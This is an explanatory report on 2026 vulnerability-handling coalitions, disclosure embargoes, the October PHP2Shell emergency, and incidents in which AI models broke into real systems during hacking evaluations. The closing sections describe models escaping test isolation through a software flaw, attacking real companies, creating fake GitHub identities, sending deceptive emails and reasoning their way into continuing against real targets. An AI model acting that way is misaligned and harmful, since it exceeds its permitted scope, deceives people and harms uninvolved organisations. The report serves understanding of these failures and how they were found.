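The platform was due to start taking automated reports in September. Around then Robinson told Sonatype, itself a member, that his team was running a beta test with a small group of maintainers. It isn't clear whether or when the service opened fully, and the Linux Foundation does not seem to have published a count of flaws fixed through it.

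### Athena, OSERA and Lightwell

Other groups with similar aims appeared within weeks of Akrites.

| | Announced | Led by | Who takes part | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lightwell** | May | IBM and Red Hat | The two companies | Red Hat's business customers |
| **Athena** | Mid-June | Chainguard | About two dozen companies | Users of its repaired versions, and maintainers |
| **OSERA** | June | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | Financial firms | Financial firms |
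| **Akrites** | June 25 | The Linux Foundation | 24 organizations by about September | Everyone who uses the software |

Athena arose from the same demand as Akrites. Quincy Castro of Chainguard, a company that sells secured builds of open-source software, told Poireault that banks had found flaws with frontier models and were "not equipped to fix" them. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that by the end of June Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. That is about four patches a project, an impressive rate for a coalition two weeks old, though some of the work presumably predates the announcement. The figure includes patches that maintainers may not have accepted, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 629, which counts fixes that maintainers made.

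Athena and Akrites both merge duplicates and prepare patches, but they plan to release the patches differently. Athena rebuilds an affected package as a "hardened" version before anyone publishes the flaw. Users of the hardened version are protected early, while everyone else stays exposed until the public fix. An attacker who gets hold of the hardened version can also find the flaw by comparing it with the old one. Google's Project Zero stopped counting on secrecy after a patch because attackers can make this comparison.

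Lightwell is the most commercial of the four. Poireault reports that it has $5 billion behind it, more than a thousand times what Anthropic donated to open-source groups when it launched Glasswing. A Red Hat engineer said it is meant to serve the company's business customers where the package versions they use are at risk today. This helps customers such as a bank that can't move to the newest version, and their fees can pay for the work year after year. Akrites serves more people, but it depends on members who keep lending engineers for the benefit of companies that lend none, and those members have less reason to stay once the alarm passes.

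OSERA grew out of a forum where financial firms already worked together on open-source software. Its members, like those of the banks' ISAC, have similar systems and regulators, so one firm's finding is likely to be useful to the others.

### Whether several coalitions help

Chainguard announced Athena less than two weeks before signing up as a founder of Akrites. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that the two projects are similar and share members, but the Linux Foundation's launch statement doesn't mention Athena. The founders of Akrites wrote in their letter that when dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, they "bury the maintainers under noise." Maintainers would face a milder form of the same problem if several coalitions each merged duplicates only among their own reports.

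More coalitions also mean more people who know about each flaw. Suppose each organization that knows of an unpatched flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix is out. The chance of a leak is about 5% if five organizations know, 21% if 24 know, and 38% if two coalitions of 24 know. The 1% is invented, and real leaks are not independent of one another, but the calculation shows why the number of members who see a given flaw matters more than the size of the coalition. Keeping an embargo therefore depends heavily on the need-to-know rule.

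The commercial interests differ too. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, warned in the launch statement that without coordination, fixes would scatter across different patches and copies of a project. In the same statement, Mehran Farimani of RapidFort said the answer was not to fragment open source "behind proprietary walls". Both companies sell secured versions of open-source software, and each would like the common patches to suit its own products.

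Veli (2026) worried about a different split. Linux distributors, which package software for users, already get early notice of fixes through a private mailing list, and Veli feared that Akrites would create a parallel process. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle answered that the list handles only the last stage, after a project has verified and fixed a flaw. Perron agreed and said he wanted to use the established channels. The critics seem to have been wrong on this point, because the list never did the sorting or the repairs.

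Several groups also have advantages over one. Lightwell and Akrites repair different versions of the same software, so one helps companies on old releases and the other helps companies on the latest. A single coalition would also be easier to halt, as Glasswing's partners found in June. An umbrella group like the one Kobe's volunteers set up could work here if the coalitions checked each new finding against one another's lists. They could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the reports, like those Anthropic publishes for its findings. But two people rarely describe the same bug in the same words, so the coalitions would first have to agree on what to encode, such as the file and function where the flaw is.

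### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle and promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". Poireault describes the plan as a clearinghouse for open-source software and for American companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies were to take part.

The White House said that Gold Eagle would use the government's existing powers, which don't let CISA command volunteers or private firms. The clearinghouse can therefore offer help and ask for reports, but it can't make a maintainer accept a patch. The government's earlier attempt to collect information from companies automatically had few contributors. Gold Eagle might do better, because a company with many flaws it can't fix wants to hand them over, while a company that reports an attack gets little back.

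A government that stores unpatched flaws could exploit them first, a risk the Cyber Safety Review Board saw in China's two-day rule. Gold Eagle doesn't force anyone to report, but maintainers abroad have some reason to hesitate because the Defense Department includes the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks. Robinson told TFiR that he was talking to Gold Eagle, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and officials in Japan and other countries. He said Akrites had to be neutral because open-source projects have no nationality.

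In early September the clearinghouse was still a plan, and whether it has handled any reports since is unclear.

### What is left of the embargo

Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle all assume that defenders can keep a flaw secret while they fix it. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, doubts that they still can. He maintains software for the programming language OCaml, including cohttp, a component for web servers. In August the trading firm Jane Street told him privately that someone using Claude Fable had found a flaw in cohttp. An attacker could use a specially written web address to read files outside the folder a server was meant to publish.

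Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to look for related problems, but it refused because he had no access through Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several, and his own AI agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that other developers could check it. Their review normally takes a few days, and he would usually allow a week or two before the release. Within about ten minutes of his post, his website was receiving requests that used the same pattern as the flaw. He concluded that automated watchers were reading public code changes and that a rumor of a bug is now enough for an attacker's agent to find it.

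The ten minutes are the weaker part of his evidence, because scanners have been trying this kind of address across the web for decades and he doesn't say how often his server saw such requests the week before. The stronger part, which doesn't depend on his server logs, is that an ordinary developer using a model available to anyone had an exploit almost at once, starting from little more than the type of flaw.

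He also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their catalog descriptions and one when it didn't. A catalog description contains much more information than a rumor, and the same result suggests that secrecy protected users quite well in 2024, provided nobody leaked. Models have since learned to find flaws without a hint, so an attacker may not need a leak.

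Other developers had been arguing since the spring about whether to embargo flaws found with language models. In April Jeremy Stanley of OpenStack, a cloud software project, wrote on oss-security that he was tempted to treat any such flaw as easy for others to find, and to stop embargoing them. Coopersmith (2026) replied in May with links suggesting that maintainers of Linux and of three widely used domain name servers agreed.

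Willy Tarreau, another participant, had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. According to an exchange that Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux maintainer, quoted in the same discussion, Tarreau now publishes fixes quickly and leaves revealing details out of the notes. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also causes the people who package the software to miss some security fixes. An AI model that reads every change is less likely to miss them, so vague notes may now mislead defenders more than attackers. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, describes a Linux fix published this way. The people who knew its importance had agreed to say nothing for a few days, but an outsider recognized its purpose and announced it, which ended the embargo.

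Projects have responded in different ways:

- **Linux** now publishes reports that seem to come from AI immediately, on the theory that attackers can find the same flaws.
- **GNOME** cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 1. GNOME (2026) calls the Linux policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressed to fix a flaw urgently.
- **CPANSec**, which handles flaws in add-ons for the language Perl, cut its default from 28 days to 14 but lets authors ask for more time.

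GNOME's reasons for its July policy have little to do with attackers. Its maintainers nearly always fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or never fixed it, so keeping it secret longer gained nothing. Once a flaw was public, other contributors sometimes stepped in. The person who had tracked GNOME's security reports since November 2020 was tired of it and planned to stop taking new ones on November 1, 2026. Nobody had volunteered to take over when the policy came out.

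CPANSec tries to balance the unfairness of immediate publication to volunteers who fix code in their spare time against the unfairness of a long delay to users who could protect themselves if they knew. It cites a consensus among security experts that flaws AI can find are already public, though it supports this with two mailing list posts and an essay. Some Perl authors disliked the change.

Linux distributors have long used short embargoes. Openwall, which hosts their private list, allows at most 14 days. In February and March 2026, an OpenStack flaw stayed on the list for 11.7 days and a group of Linux flaws for 14.2, slightly over the limit. Two weeks are enough because these embargoes begin when a fix is nearly ready.

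Akrites' duplicate reports are among the best public evidence of how often people independently find the same flaw. If about three in ten reports repeat one already sent by someone else, attackers with the same models are probably finding many of those flaws too. The rate may overstate this, because some repeats may come from a single sender, as some of Anthropic's did, and companies that scan the same popular packages will overlap more with each other than with attackers who look elsewhere. Even so, the 90 days in OpenSSF's policy look long. Much of that time would go to work Akrites plans to do before it contacts the maintainer, so the one person who could warn the software's users may not know about the flaw in the meantime.

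## The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Researchers had reported the flaws ten weeks earlier, and close to 100 organizations were preparing in secret when word got out two days before the planned release. The flaws, which security researchers call PHP2Shell, were about as widespread as Log4Shell and were a test of that year's coalitions.

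### A problem PHP's developers noticed in 2024

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which gave an attacker a way to take control. On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, an attacker could trigger this flaw before any of the site's own code ran. A second, related flaw could cause PHP to go on using memory from an earlier request after a fatal error. According to the security firm Wiz, quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), at least one of the two flaws affects every PHP version from the past decade.

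The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, recounts the history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation arranged an outside audit in 2024. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem, but nobody found a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs. Some would have broken older programs, some would have made servers easier to crash, and some would have required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team acted only when everyone agreed and worried about what a bad repair would break, so it repeatedly dropped and resumed the work for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving toward majority decisions.

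Members of the Conficker Working Group had said that consensus kept rivals together, but their decisions rarely hurt any member much, and they faced a daily deadline because of the worm. PHP's team had no deadline, and every available repair would have hurt somebody.

### Ten weeks under embargo

Several of the year's efforts had reached PHP by the summer. Alpha-Omega, Akrites's first funder, paid for a new security team that the PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May, and also helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos. The foundation doesn't credit that scan with finding either flaw, and it is unclear whether the model missed them.

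The foundation then got PHP into Patch the Planet, a program through which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models (Krazit 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). The security firm Calif began an audit under the program on July 30. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz followed on August 24. The two reports on one day suggest that others could have found the flaw too, though Calif and OpenAI were both examining PHP because of the same program.

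In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the response for the foundation, describes the work beyond repairing PHP itself. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a packaged version from a Linux distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or a ready-made image from Docker Hub. The team therefore gave distributors the patch early. It also helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports, and worked with Cloudflare and other firewall companies so they could filter attacks before release day. Where the team knew nobody at a large cloud host, OpenAI and Wiz made the contact. As in earlier cases, the response depended on personal contacts, but this time an AI company supplied some of them.

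Three developers whom the foundation pays full time did much of the repair, working day and night to find every place where the error pattern occurred. Log4j's maintainers had no such staff. Even with paid developers, PHP had a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, preparing installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The security team was also sorting ordinary reports, and since July 1 more than 100 of them had turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

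Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle don't appear as organizers in the accounts Barnes collected from people involved, though two of Akrites' founders, OpenAI and Chainguard, took part. The coalitions of 2026 thus supplied money, models and contacts, while PHP's team ran the response through a temporary group that shared a Slack channel. In the disaster sociologists' terms, this was mostly an expanding group, because distributors and firewall companies did their regular work through a new structure.

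The group was large for one that had to keep a secret. If each organization had a 1% chance of leaking, the invented figure used earlier for Akrites, the chance of at least one leak among 100 organizations would be 63%.

### The leak

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) traces the leak from the foundation's statement, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reconstructs what one member did. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from Amazon and others. Amazon and the security firm OffSeq both run honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to record attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers the first 48 hours on its own. All times are in UTC.

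| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **October 16, night** | Chainguard, tipped off that something is coming in PHP, finds the flaw itself | Barnes |
| **October 17** | Amazon's decoys record an attempt to exploit it | Tsai |
| **October 20, about 15:00** | The flaws' catalog numbers circulate on forums and social media | Constantin |
| **October 20, about 20:00** | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it | Constantin |
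| **October 20, 21:57** | The first request resembling an exploit reaches OffSeq's decoys | OffSeq |
| **October 21, 02:00 to 08:00** | Amazon's decoys record further attempts, apparently by several attackers | Tsai |
| **October 21, 03:02** | Cloudflare turns on its filters | Krebs |
| **October 21, 07:41** | Chainguard publishes repaired versions | Barnes |
| **October 21, 13:40** | PHP releases the fixes | EconoTimes |

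The post listing the catalog numbers revealed little. It had no technical details, and it gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. The person who posted it later said they hadn't known about any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif's video did more harm, because copies survived and, by the foundation's account, sped up other people's work on exploits. Two of the three breaches came from members of the group, Calif and Chainguard.

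PHP's team responded by announcing the release publicly and moving it from October 22 to 21. According to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team reserved the right to release earlier if details got out or attacks appeared. It didn't release the fixes immediately because distributors were still packaging them, and most users would have learned of the flaw before they had an easy way to update. Developer Daniel Scherzer pushed the changes into the public code at 6:30 a.m. on four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Because of the leak, defenders lost only one day of about ten weeks of preparation, but distributors were finishing their work that day. Hosting companies also had to deal with a Node.js security release on October 21.

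### Chainguard's early release

Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, gave three reasons for publishing the repaired versions about six hours early. He said that Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, using a frontier model and a basic prompt, that much was already public, and that several security vendors in the group had confirmed attacks. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and he made the builds available to everyone, not only customers.

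Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation who wrote its statement, answered that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts. He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Neither account includes details of who was told what, or when.

Records that Amazon published afterwards partly support both men. Several attackers seem to have been trying exploits in the hours around Lorenc's decision, but Amazon couldn't tell whether any attempt would have worked on a real server. In its notice, PHP had reserved the right to release earlier if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared, but hadn't specified whether failed attempts counted. Barnes, who thinks Chainguard was wrong, points out that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last.

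The foundation complained mainly that attackers could study the repaired builds while everyone else waited. OffSeq's data contain no sign that this helped attackers. A second kind of attack, which abuses the way PHP tracks the progress of uploads, first reached OffSeq's decoys at 16:21, after the official release. But only nine addresses attacked the decoys in 48 hours, and an attacker who had learned something valuable from the builds would not necessarily have tried it there.

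Chainguard, too, had planned to release repairs before disclosure, through Athena. The PHP team depended on every distributor waiting until disclosure, and it could only object when one didn't.

### Sites that went dark

Many organizations chose to shut their sites until they could patch. Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, reports that security agencies in the UK, the EU and the US advised anyone who couldn't patch at once to consider this. The websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center went down that day. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, puts the total in the hundreds.

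The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took several supporting systems offline as a precaution and warned that its wikis might fail too. Some readers couldn't reach parts of Wikipedia. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) cites 3,195 complaints on an outage-tracking site at 15:35, though Wikimedia didn't link them to the maintenance. The foundation finished the maintenance at 00:30 on October 22, almost 11 hours after the fixes came out. There is no good estimate of the overall harm from the shutdowns.

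Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted in what some called "Black October". The answer depends on what a site does. Suppose ten hours offline costs a city council $50,000 in extra phone calls and delayed payments, and cleaning up after a break-in costs $2 million. The shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 2.5 percentage points. With hindsight, the risk for an average site was probably far lower, but on the morning of October 21 officials had seen a video of a working exploit and reports of attacks, and an estimate of 2.5% would not have seemed high. A site that handles medical appointments would need a larger risk to justify closing than one that mostly displays information, which loses little in a day offline.

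Going offline also requires no coalition. Each owner could decide alone and got the whole benefit, so the choice had no free-rider problem.

### What attackers managed

When the fixes came out, PHP's security team knew of no exploit that worked outside the researchers' own tests. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity then found evidence on his decoys that somebody had run code on an Apache server with PHP 8.4.26, one release behind the fixed version. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against these decoys but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

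In November, researchers at the security firm Dream, whose report Tsai quotes, described a more serious case. They said that on October 25 they had found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign against 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. Because PHP2Shell gives an attacker only the permissions of the PHP program, the intruders had combined it with an operating system flaw to take full control. This is one company's account, but if it is right, real break-ins were already happening while the public evidence came from decoys, and more may still be undiscovered.

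The October fixes were also incomplete, as Log4j's first patch had been. Two days after the release, PHP warned of a related flaw in upload tracking and told users to turn the feature off. Dusch considered the flaw minor because it needs very particular conditions. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the fix was not due until November 19. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the updates that day fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

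### Why the damage was limited

Fast patching is the explanation that gives the coalition the most credit. DreamHost, a large hosting company, had updated its entire network by October 22, which protected customers who did nothing. Four minutes after the release, WordPress published *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which told site owners to update. Others were slower. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent October 21 checking whether their servers used PHP, looking for the right package and trying to confirm that the update had worked.

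Many servers may never get the fix. Greig cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them (15%) showed a version that PHP no longer supports, and only 85,000 showed the newest releases from before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. Their estimate is much higher than the scan's 15%, perhaps partly because many servers hide their version. Figures on how many servers installed the fix in the following weeks are hard to find.

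Filtering by large intermediaries was faster than patching. Cloudflare (2026) turned on protection for its customers by default more than ten hours before the fixes came out. It had seen traffic aimed at the flaws, but EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) notes that Cloudflare's report didn't establish whether any customer had suffered a breach, so we can't tell from the report how many break-ins the filters stopped. On October 27 Cloudflare (2026) invited outside researchers to try to get past the filters, a sensible test because engineers had written the rules before most attackers had a working method.

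Neither explanation accounts for servers that had no patch and no filter. If Cisco's estimate is even roughly right, there were many of them, and attackers should have compromised them in large numbers once they had a reliable exploit. Nobody reported compromises on that scale in the first days.

The difficulty of the exploit explains this better. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose video Tsai links to, explained that an attacker has to hit the right slot in the server's memory. That is feasible on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests change the order of the slots. Wiz reported in late October that it had found no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary target. Dusch checked several exploits that people had demonstrated online and found that they worked only on specially modified installations. Perplexity's result is consistent with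 this, since a decoy has few ordinary visitors. But some of Wiz's partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets, so the difficulty may have delayed attacks rather than prevented them.

Luck probably played a part. Whoever targeted Amazon's decoy on October 17 had some knowledge of the flaw four days before the fix and more than three days before Cloudflare turned on its filters, so neither patching nor filtering can explain why those days passed quietly. Perhaps the attempt didn't work, or the attacker preferred a few valuable targets to a noisy campaign, or the request came from someone in the group testing an exploit through an anonymous connection. Amazon thought an attacker was more likely but didn't know how one would have got the information.

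## When AI systems were the intruders, summer and autumn 2026

The October attacks on PHP servers were deliberate, but earlier in 2026 AI models had broken into the computers of several organizations that nobody had told them to attack. The models were taking security tests, which developers run before a release to measure how well a model can hack, usually with its safeguards switched off. The typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems instead.

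The causes were mostly ordinary mistakes. Irregular, a security firm that ran tests for all four developers, had accidentally left some test machines connected to the internet. It also gave a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). A source told Sabin, in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on the procedures, so each side expected the tests to run differently. In a separate test inside OpenAI, the machines were isolated, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected those machines to approved downloads.

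### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, is the only victim known to have discovered a break-in on its own. OpenAI's models took control of parts of its systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and its staff shut the intruder out. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent ran from start to finish. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

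OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On July 17 OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in one of the company's tests, but they saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21.

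Each company had half of the evidence, and they took four days after the first disclosure to combine it. Hugging Face's post included none of the technical indicators that an ISAC would circulate. If Hugging Face's investigators already had the server's name on July 16 and had published it, OpenAI might have recognized the server that day.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't realize what had happened until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

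When Hugging Face sent records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis that week, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access program. Defenders would need this kind of access before an attack, since applying during one delays help.

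The two companies then investigated together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review. OpenAI also worked with JFrog, which makes the software that had the previously unknown flaw, to test fixes. It brought in CrowdStrike to check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to assess the models' behavior. This was the closest thing to a joint defense that summer, though it paired the victim with the company responsible for the harm.

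### From one disclosure to the next

OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs within two days, on July 23 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). That day, staff found signs that Claude models had reached the internet, and they stopped all hacking tests. By the next day they had identified three break-ins. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims, one of them a security company. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

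In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that it also needed to isolate its test machines better, and it moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. This is the clearest case of one laboratory changing its conduct because of another's warning. But the warning was a public post, so Anthropic could read it no sooner than anyone else, and OpenAI published it only after the victim had announced the attack.

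Warnings then reached other rivals through Irregular. OpenAI (2026) wrote on August 4 that Irregular had told it on July 29 about a second case, in which OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. Irregular told Meta and Google at about the same time. The timing suggests that Anthropic's message of July 27 led Irregular to check the tests it had run for other clients. Because all four competitors depended on the same contractor, a single mistake had spread to all of them, but Irregular could also correct it for all four at once without their having to agree on anything.

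Irregular was also the only company that could have seen the whole pattern. In at least one test for each of the four developers, a model targeted a real company or website that shared its name with a fictional target. The published accounts don't name the victims. If the developers used the same exercise, several of their models may have attacked the same firm, and none of the developers would have known about the others' attacks.

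| Developer of the models | When they got in | Who found out first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (Hugging Face) | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role |
| **Anthropic** (four incidents) | From January | Anthropic, in July and August | July 30 and September 9 |
| **OpenAI** (Irregular's test) | Undated | Irregular | August 4 |
| **Meta** (Irregular's test) | Undated | Irregular | August 5 |
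| **Google** (three companies) | May | Irregular | September 18 |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI** (AISI's test) | From July 25 | AISI, on July 28 | August 4 |

The last incident in the table happened at AISI, the UK government's testing institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people. OpenAI's model also reused a credential that Anthropic's agent had left in public, so neither developer could have reconstructed the events from its own records.

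AISI told OpenAI about the activity on August 3, six days after noticing it, so a government agency knew before the developer did. AISI also worked with GitHub to clean up what the models had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

Other officials seem to have learned later. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident that cites a Reuters story, which suggests that the senders relied on the press. The letter calls for federal standards for testing and containment and for a duty to disclose such incidents.

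### Late and incomplete accounts

Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had the story. The Information broke the news of Meta's incident, and *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and that it considered public disclosure unnecessary. Google took longer than Meta to confirm its incident, doing so seven weeks after learning of the break-ins, once *The Wall Street Journal* had written about them.

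Google's position is partly defensible. The company made sure that the three victims knew, it found no damage, and Irregular had fixed the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had described the same fault by early August, so Google's silence probably did its rivals little harm. But it left outsiders with too low a count of these incidents while lawmakers were deciding whether to regulate such tests.

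Early accounts can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended), partly because the models had treated the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in its September 9 assessment. Its researchers had rerun parts of the tests with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly in pursuit of a task. A developer relying only on the July account might have fixed its network settings without changing its training.

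The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It said it had wanted to disclose quickly in July. That early disclosure prompted Irregular and its other clients to act, so it was probably worth the errors.

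### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and six days after OpenAI admitted its role. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counts nearly 40 member companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Adobe, SAP, SpaceX and the Linux Foundation. Organizing that many members probably took longer than 11 days, so the attack may have given Nvidia a good moment to announce something it was already preparing.

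NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a plan to fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies, building on Akrites and OpenSSF's work. Members are also developing open tools to identify AI agents, isolate them and scan their code with several models. Nvidia argued that defenders need both closed and open models, and it could point to Hugging Face's trouble with blocked requests as an example. The Trump administration was then considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run such models themselves.

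Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing, and Muncaster found no explanation. All three were founding members of Akrites, so they were evidently willing to work with the Linux Foundation and one another. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, said that the leading developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suspected many such initiatives were trying to set standards before governments could legislate.

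By September 2 the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation, which offered itself as neutral ground for competitors (Virtualization Review, 2026). The move may make it easier for the missing firms to join a group that a major supplier started. But the alliance has announced only tools and repairs, so a developer whose model has just broken into someone's network would still have to find its own way to warn others.

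### The open letter of August 27

A month later the three missing firms signed an open letter together with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike and many others. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counts nearly 130 signatories. The text, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that attacks using AI will become far more widespread within months, and it has requests for four groups:

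- **Every organization** should treat security as an urgent matter for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work.
- **Security companies** should test defenses against the strongest models, help operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools, and share threat information.
- **Governments** should pay for defense where services such as hospitals and water utilities can't, coordinate responses across borders, and impose costs on attackers.
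- **AI developers** should give defenders access to models, funding and training, and make it possible to trace what an AI agent has done and who is accountable for it.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the letter sets no deadlines and that its signatories promised no particular investments. Only OpenAI added its own commitments, including subsidized access to its security models for public bodies, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Nearly 130 organizations could probably agree on the text because it required so little of them.

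The letter also asks AI developers to share threat assessments with governments, security partners and maintainers. It doesn't ask them to tell each other, or anyone else, when their own models break into a real system, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents within the previous six weeks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* contrasts the letter with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which made some reporting compulsory from September 11. Manufacturers of connected products must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. These duties overlap with only part of the letter. An unreleased model being tested probably doesn't count as a product under the Act.

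### Stopping one company's models

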